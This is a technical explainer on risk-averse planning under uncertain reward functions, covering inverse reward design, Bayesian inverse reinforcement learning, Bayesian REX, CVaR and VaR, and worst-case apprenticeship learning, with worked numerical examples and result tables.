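# Risk-averse planning over inferred reward functions

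## Uncertain reward functions and measures of risk

Risk-averse planning over inferred reward functions is a way of controlling robots and other artificial agents when nobody can state exactly what the agent should do. The agent tries to collect a high total score from a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions. People seldom supply the right reward function. They write an approximation, demonstrate the task, or pick the better of two attempts, and many different reward functions fit this evidence. The planner keeps all the candidates, assigns each a probability, and chooses behaviour that still does tolerably well if an unfavourable candidate is the true one.

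In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) started from a designer's reward function, inferred what else she might have meant, and planned for the worst possibility. Planning for the worst can make an agent too cautious. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) therefore used a measure from finance that averages over the worst fraction of outcomes. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) adapted this method to simulated robots that move continuously in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*.

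The 2017 paper explains the problem with a story about an engineer. She wants a robot that drives to a target, and she expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths. She trains a perception system to recognise those kinds of ground, then writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. Out in the world the robot comes to lava. The perception system has no training data for lava, so its classification there is meaningless, and the reward computed from that classification is arbitrary. If the arbitrary value happens to be high enough, a robot that maximises the written reward drives in. The reward function she wrote, the proxy reward, had served her purpose everywhere she tested it. It differed from the true reward, the one she intended, on ground she had not thought about. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later built a gridworld called Lavaland around the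 story.)

### Rewards, features and returns

The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of sets of states and actions, a reward function, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. The process also needs some limit on future rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fix the number of steps, while Brown and colleagues multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return of a path is the total reward along it, after any discounting, and the return of a policy is the expected return of the paths it produces.

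Most of the work on this subject assumes a linear reward. Each state has measured properties, called features, such as "this square is dirt", and each feature has a weight. Add up the features along a path and the result is the path's feature counts, φ. Take the expected, discounted version for a policy and the result is the policy's feature counts, μ. The return is then the sum of each count times its weight:

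return = μᵀw

A path over twelve squares of dirt and three of lava has a return of twelve times the dirt weight plus three times the lava weight. On a training map without lava, the lava count is zero for every path. The lava weight could therefore take any value without changing the robot's behaviour there, so good behaviour on the training map is no evidence about the lava weight.

The papers differ in tone on how restrictive the linear form is. Brown and colleagues consider it not necessarily restrictive, because a feature can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list it among their key limitations, because if a terrain map held only red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would represent the true reward well. Both points are right, so how well the linear form works depends on the choice of features.

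The posterior over rewards assigns a probability to each candidate reward function, or each weight vector w, given evidence such as a proxy reward, demonstrations or comparisons between attempts. The posterior rarely has a usable formula, so a sampling program usually draws a finite list of weight vectors from it, and the planner treats that list as the distribution.

### Why the average hides the uncertainty

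The obvious way to use a posterior is to choose the policy with the highest expected return over all the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in an appendix that this throws away the uncertainty that the inference worked to obtain. The reason takes one line. The feature counts μ depend on the policy and on how the world moves, but not on which reward function is true, so they come out of the expectation:

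E[μᵀw] = μᵀE[w]

The right-hand side is the return under the reward function whose weights are the posterior means. A policy that maximises one side also maximises the other. The argument also holds without linear features, because any policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy collects each one. Javed and colleagues derive the same equivalence for their own algorithm.

A small example makes the loss visible. A patch of uncertain ground lies across a robot's direct route to its goal; it is probably easy to cross, but it may hide mud or holes. Entering the patch adds one of five amounts to the return, depending on which reward function is true:

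| Amount added | −500 | −40 | 0 | +40 | +50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The numbers come from a point-mass navigation task in Javed and colleagues' paper. Their printed formula subtracts the amount, but their text describes entering the patch as favourable on average, which makes sense only if the amounts are gains. Going round the patch adds 0 here, to keep the arithmetic simple.

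The mean is −25 − 2 + 0 + 12 + 20 = +5, so an agent that maximises expected return enters the patch. An agent certain that the patch is worth +5 would do the same. In the lava example, if the candidate weights on lava are spread evenly around zero, their mean is zero, so the robot treats lava as neutral ground and takes the short route across it. This equivalence assumes that the agent commits to a policy and cannot learn more about the reward along the way. If it could stop and ask someone, the spread of the candidates would matter again, because the answer could improve its decision.

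The averaging agent is rational to enter if the five amounts and their probabilities are correct and a mean of +5 is worth a 5% risk of −500. But the decision depends heavily on the rarest entry in the table. Moving one percentage point of probability from +50 to −500 lowers the mean to −0.5, and changing −500 to −600 at the original probabilities lowers it to zero. A posterior inferred from a few demonstrations, or from a reward function written for other terrain, is unlikely to be that accurate in its tail. Some applications also cannot tolerate the bad case even when the odds are good; Brown and colleagues name medicine and autonomous driving.

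### Worst case, value at risk and conditional value at risk

A risk measure turns a distribution of returns into one number, giving extra weight to low returns. When the reward function is uncertain, a policy's return is a random variable X, with one possible value for each candidate reward function. The planner looks for the policy that scores highest on the chosen measure.

Worst-case planning, also called maximin, scores a policy by its lowest return over the sampled reward functions. Entering the patch scores −500 and going round scores 0, so the robot goes round. The score doesn't depend on how probable each sampled candidate is. Entering would still score −500 if the candidate giving that return had one chance in two thousand. Probabilities do affect which candidates are sampled, so "worst case" in this literature means the worst reward function in the sample, which may not be the worst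 in the distribution. Twenty random draws from the example's distribution miss the −500 candidate about 36% of the time, which leaves a worst case of −40 or better.

Value at risk (VaR) is a single point of the return distribution. For a level α, it is the highest return that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α. In the example, the return is −40 or better with probability 0.95 and 0 or better with probability 0.90, so VaR is −40 at α = 0.95 and 0 at α = 0.90.

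VaR is a poor guide to catastrophes because it doesn't depend on how bad outcomes are beyond its threshold. If the −500 in the example were −5,000, VaR at α = 0.95 would still be −40. VaR can also jump with a small change in α, and in the example it falls from −40 to −500 as soon as α rises above 0.95. It is also hard to optimise, since Brown and colleagues cite an earlier proof that finding the policy with the best VaR under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently on large problems.

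Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst 1 − α share of the distribution. At α = 0.95, the worst 5% of the example consists entirely of the −500 outcome, so CVaR is −500. At α = 0.90, the worst 10% is half −500 and half −40, so CVaR is −270. At α = 0, the average covers the whole distribution, so CVaR is the mean, +5. Raising α moves CVaR from the mean towards the worst case, and once 1 − α is no larger than the probability of the worst outcome, CVaR equals the worst-case return.

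The same calculation shows how cautious CVaR is. An agent that maximises CVaR alone enters the patch only if α is below 0.1, which means the tail covers more than nine tenths of the distribution. Brown and colleagues describe 0.9 to 1 as the typical range of α for risk-sensitive applications. Anywhere in that range the agent stays out, even though entering has a 70% chance of being the better choice.

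### The formula for discrete samples

Textbooks often define CVaR more simply, as the mean of the outcomes at or below VaR. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions but can differ for a list of samples. At α = 0.95, the example's VaR is −40, and the outcomes at or below it are −500 and −40, with a mean of −270. This is badly wrong as a figure for the worst 5%, because including the whole −40 outcome gives the tail 10% of the probability instead of 5%.

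Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced a formula that avoids the difficulty. They were working on investment portfolios, and at first they assumed continuous distributions and put off the discrete case. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, then proved that the formula holds for any distribution with a finite mean. They measure losses and minimise; with the signs reversed to suit returns, it reads

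CVaR = max over σ of ( σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α) )

Here σ is a trial threshold, and (σ − X)₊ is the shortfall, the amount by which X falls below σ, or zero if it does not. Raising σ by one unit adds one to the first term and increases the expected shortfall by the probability that X lies below σ. The formula divides the expected shortfall by 1 − α and subtracts the result, so raising σ increases the expression while that probability is less than 1 − α and decreases it once the probability is greater. The best σ is therefore VaR, where the expression equals the threshold minus the average shortfall in the tail, which is the tail's average return.

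In the example at α = 0.90, setting σ = 0 gives shortfalls of 500 and 40, each with probability 0.05, so the expected shortfall is 27. Dividing by 0.10 gives 270, and 0 − 270 = −270. Setting σ = 40 gives −350, which is lower, so the maximum is −270. At α = 0.95, setting σ = −40 leaves one shortfall of 460, with probability 0.05, so the expected shortfall is 23. Dividing by 0.05 gives 460, and −40 − 460 = −500. With a finite list, the search is short because the maximum always occurs at one of the listed returns.

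When the tail boundary splits an outcome's probability, the formula counts only the part inside the tail. At α = 0.92, the worst 8% includes all of the 5% at −500 and 3% of the 5% at −40, so CVaR is −327.5. Leaving out the −40 outcome would give −500, and including all of it would give −270. Rockafellar and Uryasev attribute CVaR's good behaviour to this splitting, which lets CVaR change smoothly with α where VaR jumps.

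| α | VaR | CVaR | Mean of outcomes at or below VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | −270 | −90 |
| 0.92 | −40 | −327.5 | −270 |
| 0.95 | −40 | −500 | −270 |

In every row, the simpler definition makes the patch look safer than it is. The error is large here because there are only five possible outcomes. With two thousand equally likely samples and no ties, the simpler definition at α = 0.95 would average the worst 101 samples instead of the worst 100, an error too small to notice. The formula has a second advantage, which remains even with large samples. Changing the policy can change which reward functions are in the tail, so a planner that had to identify the tail first would have to start again after each change. With the formula, it can adjust the policy and σ together in a single maximisation.

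### Ignorance of the reward and chance in the world

The probabilities in the example describe epistemic uncertainty, because one of the five amounts is correct and the robot lacks the evidence to tell which. The same table could describe aleatoric uncertainty about a patch where everybody agrees on the reward but the outcome of each crossing depends on luck, perhaps because the ground shifts.

Uncertainty about the ground and uncertainty about the reward give the same mean, VaR and CVaR for a single crossing, but they differ over repeated crossings. Over ten thousand crossings of the shifting ground, good and bad luck cancel, and the average reward settles close to +5 per crossing. If the reward is uncertain instead, there is a 0.05 probability that every one of the ten thousand crossings loses 500. A robot deployed in many copies, or for years, repeats the same wrong guess about the reward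 each time. However, one reliable answer from the designer would remove the uncertainty about the reward, which is not possible for the shifting ground.

Brown and colleagues' BROIL and its policy-gradient successor PG-BROIL apply CVaR only to epistemic uncertainty. For each candidate reward, they average the return over the random outcomes of movement, and then they apply CVaR across the candidates. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of slipping off a ledge, and every candidate reward scores the fall at −500. The risk lowers the expected return by 5 under every candidate, so it also lowers the CVaR by 5. Such a planner can be extremely cautious about terrain whose reward is uncertain while staying risk-neutral about accidents whose probability and reward are known.

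Another line of work uses similar terms but focuses on risk from chance events in the environment rather than from uncertainty about the reward function. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the discriminator cannot distinguish. Risk-Averse Imitation Learning (RAIL) adds CVaR to GAIL. As Javed and colleagues describe it, the tail in RAIL consists of unlucky paths under a single reward function, the discriminator's. According to Brown and colleagues, risk-sensitive GAIL (RS-GAIL) also focuses on chance events, assumes that the expert is already cautious, and trains the agent to match the expert's attitude to risk.

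Both methods suit tasks with clear goals and random hazards. A surgeon's consistent avoidance of rare complications, for example, would be worth copying. But if a careful driver has only demonstrated driving on grass and dirt, copying her caution does not show what to do about lava. Brown and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt the risk-averse imitation methods to uncertainty about the reward itself. That would require several candidate reward functions that disagree about lava, and neither method, as described, keeps more than one.

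## Inferring a distribution over reward functions

A planner that keeps several candidate reward functions needs a rule for assigning each one a probability. The methods here all use Bayes' rule. The posterior probability of a weight vector w is proportional to its probability before any evidence (the prior) times the probability that a person whose true weights are w would have produced the evidence (the likelihood). Each method therefore needs a model of how people write reward functions, act, or rank attempts. The methods differ mainly in that model and in how much planning is needed to evaluate it.

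### A written reward function as an observation

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who writes a reward function, runs the robot in a training environment, and keeps the function if the robot behaves well there. This function, the proxy, is therefore good evidence only about the behaviour the designer wanted in that environment. Their central assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in training earns a high true reward. Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the true reward from the proxy.

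They model the robot as a noisy planner whose probability of taking a path grows exponentially with the path's proxy return. Averaging over those paths gives φ̃, the feature counts that the proxy w̃ produces in training. A designer with true weights w values that behaviour at wᵀφ̃, and the likelihood that she writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

The parameter β describes her skill. At β = 0 she is equally likely to write any proxy, so the proxy carries no information, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to write one of the best. The normalising constant Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy she could have written, each with its own feature counts. Multiplying by the prior gives the posterior:

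P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

Suppose the training map has a route over twelve squares of dirt and a shortcut over eight squares of grass. One candidate reward function gives -1 for each square of dirt and -2 for each square of grass. The other gives -1 for every square. Half of the proxies the designer might have written would send the robot over the dirt, and the other half over the grass. The one she wrote sends it over the dirt.

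Both candidates give the dirt route a value of −12, so the numerator is the same and their likelihoods differ only through Z(w). The candidate that penalizes grass gives the shortcut a value of −16, which makes a dirt proxy the natural choice. The other gives the shortcut a value of −8, so a designer with that reward would probably have written a grass proxy. With β = 0.5, the probability of a dirt proxy is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.88 under the first candidate and e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) = 0.12 under the second. If the two candidates have equal prior probability, these figures are also their posterior probabilities.

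Without Z(w), a candidate could become more probable by giving every path a high score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the inference to how people understand speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Z(w) similarly accounts for the reward functions that the designer could have written but didn't.

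The normalizing constant Z(w) also takes the most computation. Sampling programs normally avoid unknown constants by comparing two candidates at a time, since a constant common to both cancels. Z(w) differs between candidates, so it does not cancel. Computing it exactly requires solving a planning problem for every possible proxy to find the behaviour it would produce. Statisticians call a likelihood with such a constant doubly intractable.

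The proxy enters the formula only through φ̃, so two proxies that produce the same behaviour in training lead to the same posterior. The robot therefore need not treat a lava weight of zero as correct when the designer never thought about lava. The same property is a drawback if she foresaw lava and deliberately gave it a weight of −50 but trained the robot on a map without any, because the inference would ignore the −50 too.

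*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as a random variable and the proxy as an approximation of it. In its model, once the true reward is fixed, the proxy carries no information about the environment the agent will face. Inverse reward design adds a training environment that the designer fitted the proxy to, so the robot can infer where the approximation is probably good.

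### Approximating the normalising constant

One approximation replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, the constant becomes

Ẑ(w) = exp(wᵀφ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β wᵀφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the vector of feature counts from planning with the i-th sampled proxy, and φ_w comes from planning with the candidate w. The first term has no β, which makes no difference at β = 1. The candidate is in the sum because including it worked better in practice. This is probably because a designer with true weights w can hardly do better than to write down w, and a random sample may contain nothing as good. Leaving the term out would then make Ẑ too small and the candidate too probable. The program can plan with each sampled proxy once and reuse the results, but it must still plan separately for each new candidate.

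The other approximation adds up paths instead of proxies, with ξ standing for a path through the training environment:

Z(w) = ( ∫ exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) dξ )^β

With this constant, the likelihood becomes

[ exp(wᵀφ̃) / ∫ exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) dξ ]^β

The expression in brackets is the likelihood of one demonstration with feature counts φ̃ in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established method for inferring rewards from behaviour. Raising it to the power β has the same effect as observing β such demonstrations. The robot solves the training map with the proxy, then infers rewards as if the designer had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times. A β of 20 is equivalent to twenty demonstrations, and the β of 0.5 in the two-route example is equivalent to half a demonstration.

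The exact model assumes that the designer chooses among behaviours that some proxy could produce, whereas the approximation assumes that she chooses among all paths. The robot may therefore infer that she preferred to avoid a path when no available proxy could have produced it.

Both versions also rely on the same simple model of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the model assumes mistakes are independent, and they leave systematic biases and tests with human designers to future work.

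### Demonstrations

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning applies the same reasoning to a person's actions. Ramachandran and Amir introduced it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) because demonstrations rarely determine a single reward function. In their four-state example, an expert repeatedly takes an action that leads to one of three states with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward in any one of the three would explain this, so choosing a single reward function would be arbitrary.

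The likelihood uses the optimal Q-value, Q*(s, a), which is the expected discounted return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The probability that the demonstrator picks a is a softmax over the available actions b:

P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

If two actions have Q-values of 5 and 4, the demonstrator takes the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 2. Ramachandran and Amir write α for this parameter, while later papers write β. They assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward and follows a fixed policy. The choices are then independent given the reward, so the likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of the likelihoods of its steps.

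They draw from the posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the space of reward functions. At each step, the program proposes a reward function near the current one and computes the ratio of the proposal's posterior probability to the current one's. It always moves if the proposal is more probable, and otherwise moves with probability equal to the ratio. After many steps, the walk has spent time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability, so the list of visited reward functions serves as the sample.

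The softmax's normalising constant is quick to compute because it is a short sum over actions. Q* takes much longer, because it depends on the optimal behaviour, which has to be found by solving the planning problem again for each proposed reward function. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, reduces the work by storing the best policy so far. While that policy remains optimal, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards and are quick to update. When it stops being optimal, a few improvement steps from it usually give the new optimal policy. This works when a program can list every state, but in a video game that an agent perceives as images, solving one planning problem can take hours of training.

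Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning for the mean of the posterior minimises the expected loss, so they planned for the mean and did not use the uncertainty.

### Ranked demonstrations

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, removed the repeated planning by changing the evidence. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), takes recorded attempts at a task and judgements about which of two is better. If Φᵢ and Φⱼ are the feature counts of two recordings, the probability that a person prefers j is

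P(j over i | w) = exp(β wᵀΦⱼ) / ( exp(β wᵀΦᵢ) + exp(β wᵀΦⱼ) )

To evaluate a candidate reward with this formula, the sampler only needs the scores that the reward gives to the fixed recordings. The formula doesn't refer to optimal behaviour, so the sampler never has to plan or access the environment.

To reduce the computation this scoring needs, the method uses a reward that is a weighted sum of features. It first trains a neural network on the recordings, using the rankings and several prediction tasks, such as inferring which action led from one frame to the next. It then freezes everything except the last layer. The frozen part turns each game frame into 64 features. Each recording's features need to be summed over its frames only once, so with twelve recordings, scoring a new candidate takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. Researchers still often choose linear rewards for this reason.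 *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes them as a simplification that makes reward inference tractable and explainable.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues used 66 preference labels, one for each pair of twelve recordings, to sample 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop, without using a graphics processor. They estimate that standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on the same Atari tasks needs more than ten hours of training on a powerful graphics processor for each sample. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century.

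The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. The five minutes cover only the sampling, not the network's training, and the ten-hour figure is based on training from scratch for each candidate, without a shortcut like PolicyWalk's. Neighbouring samples in the walk also resemble each other, so 100,000 of them contain less information than 100,000 independent draws. The gap is still too wide for these caveats to change the conclusion.

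Learning from rankings takes more data to match learning from good demonstrations. In a test on 100 random 6×6 gridworlds with four features, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning received optimal demonstrations, while Bayesian REX received the same number of random walks, ranked by the true reward. The table gives the average loss compared with optimal behaviour.

| Number of demonstrations | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
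|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked random walks | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

With ten or more demonstrations, ranked random walks are as useful as expert behaviour, which is impressive given how badly random walks perform. When more than five demonstrations were available and all were optimal, the older method did significantly better. It remains the natural choice when planning takes little compute and the demonstrator is competent.

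### Why an unseen feature keeps its prior

Good behaviour on a map without lava is no evidence about the lava weight, and Bayes' rule gives the exact consequence. Split the weight vector into v, the weights on features that occur in training, and u, the weight on one that doesn't. The return of every training path is vᵀφ, whatever the value of u, so u drops out of every exponential in the likelihood and in its normalising constant. The likelihood is some function L(v) of the familiar weights alone. If the prior treats v and u as independent, the posterior is

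P(v, u | evidence) ∝ L(v) P(v) P(u)

Summing over v leaves P(u | evidence) = P(u). However much evidence arrives, the weight on the unseen feature keeps its prior distribution exactly.

In the two-route example, suppose the lava weight is −10, 0 or +10, each with prior probability one third and independent of the weight on grass. Neither route contains lava, so the proxy changes only the split between the two attitudes to grass:

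| Candidate | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds grass | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.88 |
| Counts only squares | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |

Crossing three squares of lava on a new map gives a reward of −30, 0 or +30. The average is zero, while the worst case and the CVaR at α = 0.95 are both −30. If a detour adds ten squares of dirt, which lower the total reward by 10, an agent that maximises the average crosses the lava and a cautious agent takes the detour.

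The cautious choice comes from the prior, and a different prior can reverse it even when the proxy stays the same. Suppose the prior had given 98% to a lava weight of 0 and 1% each to −10 and +10. One fifth of the worst 5% of outcomes would then be −30 and the rest 0, so the CVaR would be −6, and a planner that maximises CVaR would cross. With a prior that allowed only 0 and +10, even a worst-case planner would cross. Risk-averse planning avoids unfamiliar things only if someone has already assigned enough probability to their being bad.

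Ramachandran and Amir list several priors, including the uniform and the Laplacian. The uniform prior spreads probability evenly between a lowest and a highest reward. The Laplacian peaks sharply at zero and suits problems where most states have negligible reward. They didn't intend any of these priors as a safety setting, but the choice affects how risky an unseen state appears. If rewards lie between −1 and +1, the uniform prior gives such a state a CVaR of −0.95 at α = 0.95, while a Laplacian prior with a mean absolute value of 0.1 gives −0.33, about a third as large. Brown and colleagues suggest in the BROIL paper that modellers without a good prior can use Bayesian techniques that limit the harm from a wrong one.

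The result also holds for features that do occur in training but in the same amount on every path. If every path begins by crossing one square of lava, a factor of exp(βu) appears in the numerator and in every term of the constant, so it cancels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a closely related result, that adding a fixed vector to the features of every training path leaves their posterior unchanged, both in the exact form and in the maximum-entropy approximation.

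If a hazard was present and people avoided it, what can be inferred about it depends on the kind of evidence. Suppose there is lava on the training map and the demonstrator walks round it. The softmax likelihood compares her actions with the ones she rejected, including a step towards the lava, so candidates that reward lava highly lose probability. Bayesian REX compares recordings only with each other. If every recording avoids the lava, its count is zero in all of them, and the lava weight keeps its prior distribution. A few bad recordings that touch the lava would provide the missing contrast. When Brown, Coleman and colleagues had only optimal demonstrations, they added random behaviour and ranked it below the demonstrations, which can provide this contrast.

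Everything above depends on a prior that treats the rewards of different states as independent. Ramachandran and Amir also describe a prior in which neighbouring states have related rewards, which they use for adventure games. Under this prior, evidence about a visited state also changes beliefs about the unvisited state beside it. Such a prior could help with lava if the modeller had good reason to link lava to something the robot already has evidence about, such as fire.

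Bayesian REX links the weights less deliberately. It scales every weight vector to length one, because multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change which behaviour is best. Suppose there are three features, one of them not seen in training, and the rankings fix the other two weights near 0.8 and −0.4. The squares of those two weights add up to 0.8, so the third weight must be about +0.45 or −0.45. No candidate reward function can then make the unfamiliar feature much worse than the one weighted −0.4, so this prior rules out a catastrophe ten times worse than anything in training.

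### Novelty in the posterior's tail

Results from Brown, Coleman and colleagues show that such a posterior responds to novelty. They used Bayesian REX to score several policies for the Atari game Beam Rider, including one that never acts and survives until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps. In Breakout, another policy never releases the ball. The table compares the inactive Beam Rider policy with the best partly trained one, and the Breakout policy with one trained on the single most probable reward.

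| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | VaR at α = 0.95 | Actual game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, never acts | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the policy that does nothing looks good by its mean predicted return but bad by the lower tail. The authors suspected that the learned reward function gave a small reward for every step survived, which would add up to a high mean over almost 100,000 steps. Small disagreements between candidate reward functions about the value of a step also add up, and they produce a wide spread of returns.

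In Breakout, VaR wrongly ranks the useless policy (1.0) above the excellent one (−370.2). The best recording had scored only 32, so no ranked example showed a player reaching the upper layers of bricks, and the rankings could not rule out that hitting those layers was bad. The authors then added one recording of each policy, ranked the excellent one above all the others and the useless one below them, and ran the inference again. The excellent policy's VaR rose to 289.1 and the useless policy's fell to −13.5. A wide posterior had identified unfamiliar behaviour in both games, but telling which unfamiliar behaviour was good required new evidence.

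### Newer ways to compute the posterior

Language models are now commonly trained on comparisons, and some of this work maintains a posterior. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) updates a prior with human comparisons after each episode. Its goal is low regret over the course of learning, rather than avoiding bad outcomes under unlikely rewards. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) places a posterior over the reward functions that score individual steps of a model's reasoning. The exact average over that posterior is intractable, so the method uses a weighted sum over an ensemble whose members each represent one candidate reward function.

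Research on demonstrations has attacked the planning cost from another side. Getting from rewards to optimal Q-values requires planning, but the way back takes a single step:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state. An algorithm that proposes Q-values instead of rewards can use them directly in the softmax likelihood and compute the corresponding reward from them. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) did this with ValueWalk, an MCMC sampler that scaled better than PolicyWalk and also worked in continuous spaces. A random walk still becomes slow when there are many quantities to infer.

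*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines the same idea with variational inference. Variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest member of a family of manageable distributions (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025, *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*). In the resulting method, QVIRL, a neural network gives a mean and a spread for the Q-value of any action in any state, along with the correlations between these Q-values. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrated actions probable, with a penalty when the implied distribution over rewards moves away from the prior.

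Bajgar and colleagues checked the result on 100 random 8×8 gridworlds, each with five demonstrations of five steps, using ValueWalk's samples as the reference. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain the true reward in 90% of states. QVIRL's intervals contained it in 90.1% of states and ValueWalk's in 88.8%. Intervals from AVRIL, an earlier variational method that keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values, contained it in 52.1%, so a cautious planner using AVRIL's posterior would be relying on far too overconfident reward estimates.

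They also used each posterior to plan, once for the average return and once for CVaR over the worst 10% of reward functions (α = 0.90). For every policy, they calculated the average and CVaR figures below from ValueWalk's posterior. Returns are scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 100 under the true reward. The average over other candidate reward functions can therefore exceed 100.

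| Posterior and planning goal | Average return | CVaR, worst 10% | Return under true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 112.1 | 59.9 | 75.4 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 107.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL, average | 106.4 | 49.0 | 70.8 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 89.6 | 49.7 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL, average | 5.4 | −86.3 | −22.2 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 27.1 | 14.0 | 36.7 |
| Optimal policy for the true reward | 64.0 | −4.1 | 100 |

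The last row is what we would expect from the result about unseen features. The demonstrations cover at most 25 of the 64 states, so the rewards of many others remain uncertain and could well be negative. The truly optimal policy passes through such states because they are actually harmless, but it looks very risky on the available evidence.

With QVIRL, optimising CVaR lowered average return by 16.8 points and raised CVaR by only 0.7, which is well within the standard errors. Bajgar and colleagues take the gap between QVIRL and ValueWalk as a sign that QVIRL captures the tail of the posterior less accurately than its mean. A 90% interval can have the right coverage even when the distribution outside it, which CVaR depends on, has the wrong shape. Good calibration, as usually measured, is therefore not enough to show that a posterior is suitable for risk-averse planning.

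QVIRL handles problems that were too large for earlier samplers. From twenty demonstrations and raw screen images, it averaged 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that doesn't infer a posterior over rewards, averaged 20.0 and 740. No reference sampler can handle tasks of this size, so nobody has checked QVIRL's reward intervals on these games as they were checked on the gridworlds.

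A neural network also weakens the guarantee about unseen features. In the exact calculation, the weight on an unseen feature keeps its prior. QVIRL penalizes departures from the prior only at states in the training data, and elsewhere the network extrapolates. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend also training on states the expert never visited, such as those from trial runs of the learned policy. The prior can affect the network's output at the lava only if those runs reach it or something the network treats as similar.

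## Planning for the worst sampled reward: the Lavaland experiments

Worst-case planning over unknown rewards is older than inverse reward design. It comes from apprenticeship learning, in which an agent watches an expert and tries to do at least as well. Researchers there guarded against every reward function in a set, regardless of how probable each was. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treated the problem as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward function under which that policy does worst. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, then found a faster way to solve it.

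The agent starts with several known reward functions. For a car, one might score its speed and another its distance from other cars. The true reward is a weighted average of these functions, with unknown weights. The agent looks for the policy whose smallest advantage over the expert is as large as possible:

v* = max over π of min over i of ( Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(expert) )

Here Vᵢ is the return under the i-th known function. Checking these few functions is enough to cover every weighted average of them, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest value being averaged. Copying the expert gives an advantage of zero under every function, so v* is never negative. The agent therefore does at least as well as the expert whatever the true weights are, apart from errors in estimating the expert's returns.

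Syed and colleagues find the policy with a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are weighted sums of the variables. Here the variables are the expected discounted numbers of times the policy takes each action in each state. Every return is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the program can maximise the smallest advantage. In their experiments this was up to a hundred times faster than the earlier algorithm, which played the game over many rounds.

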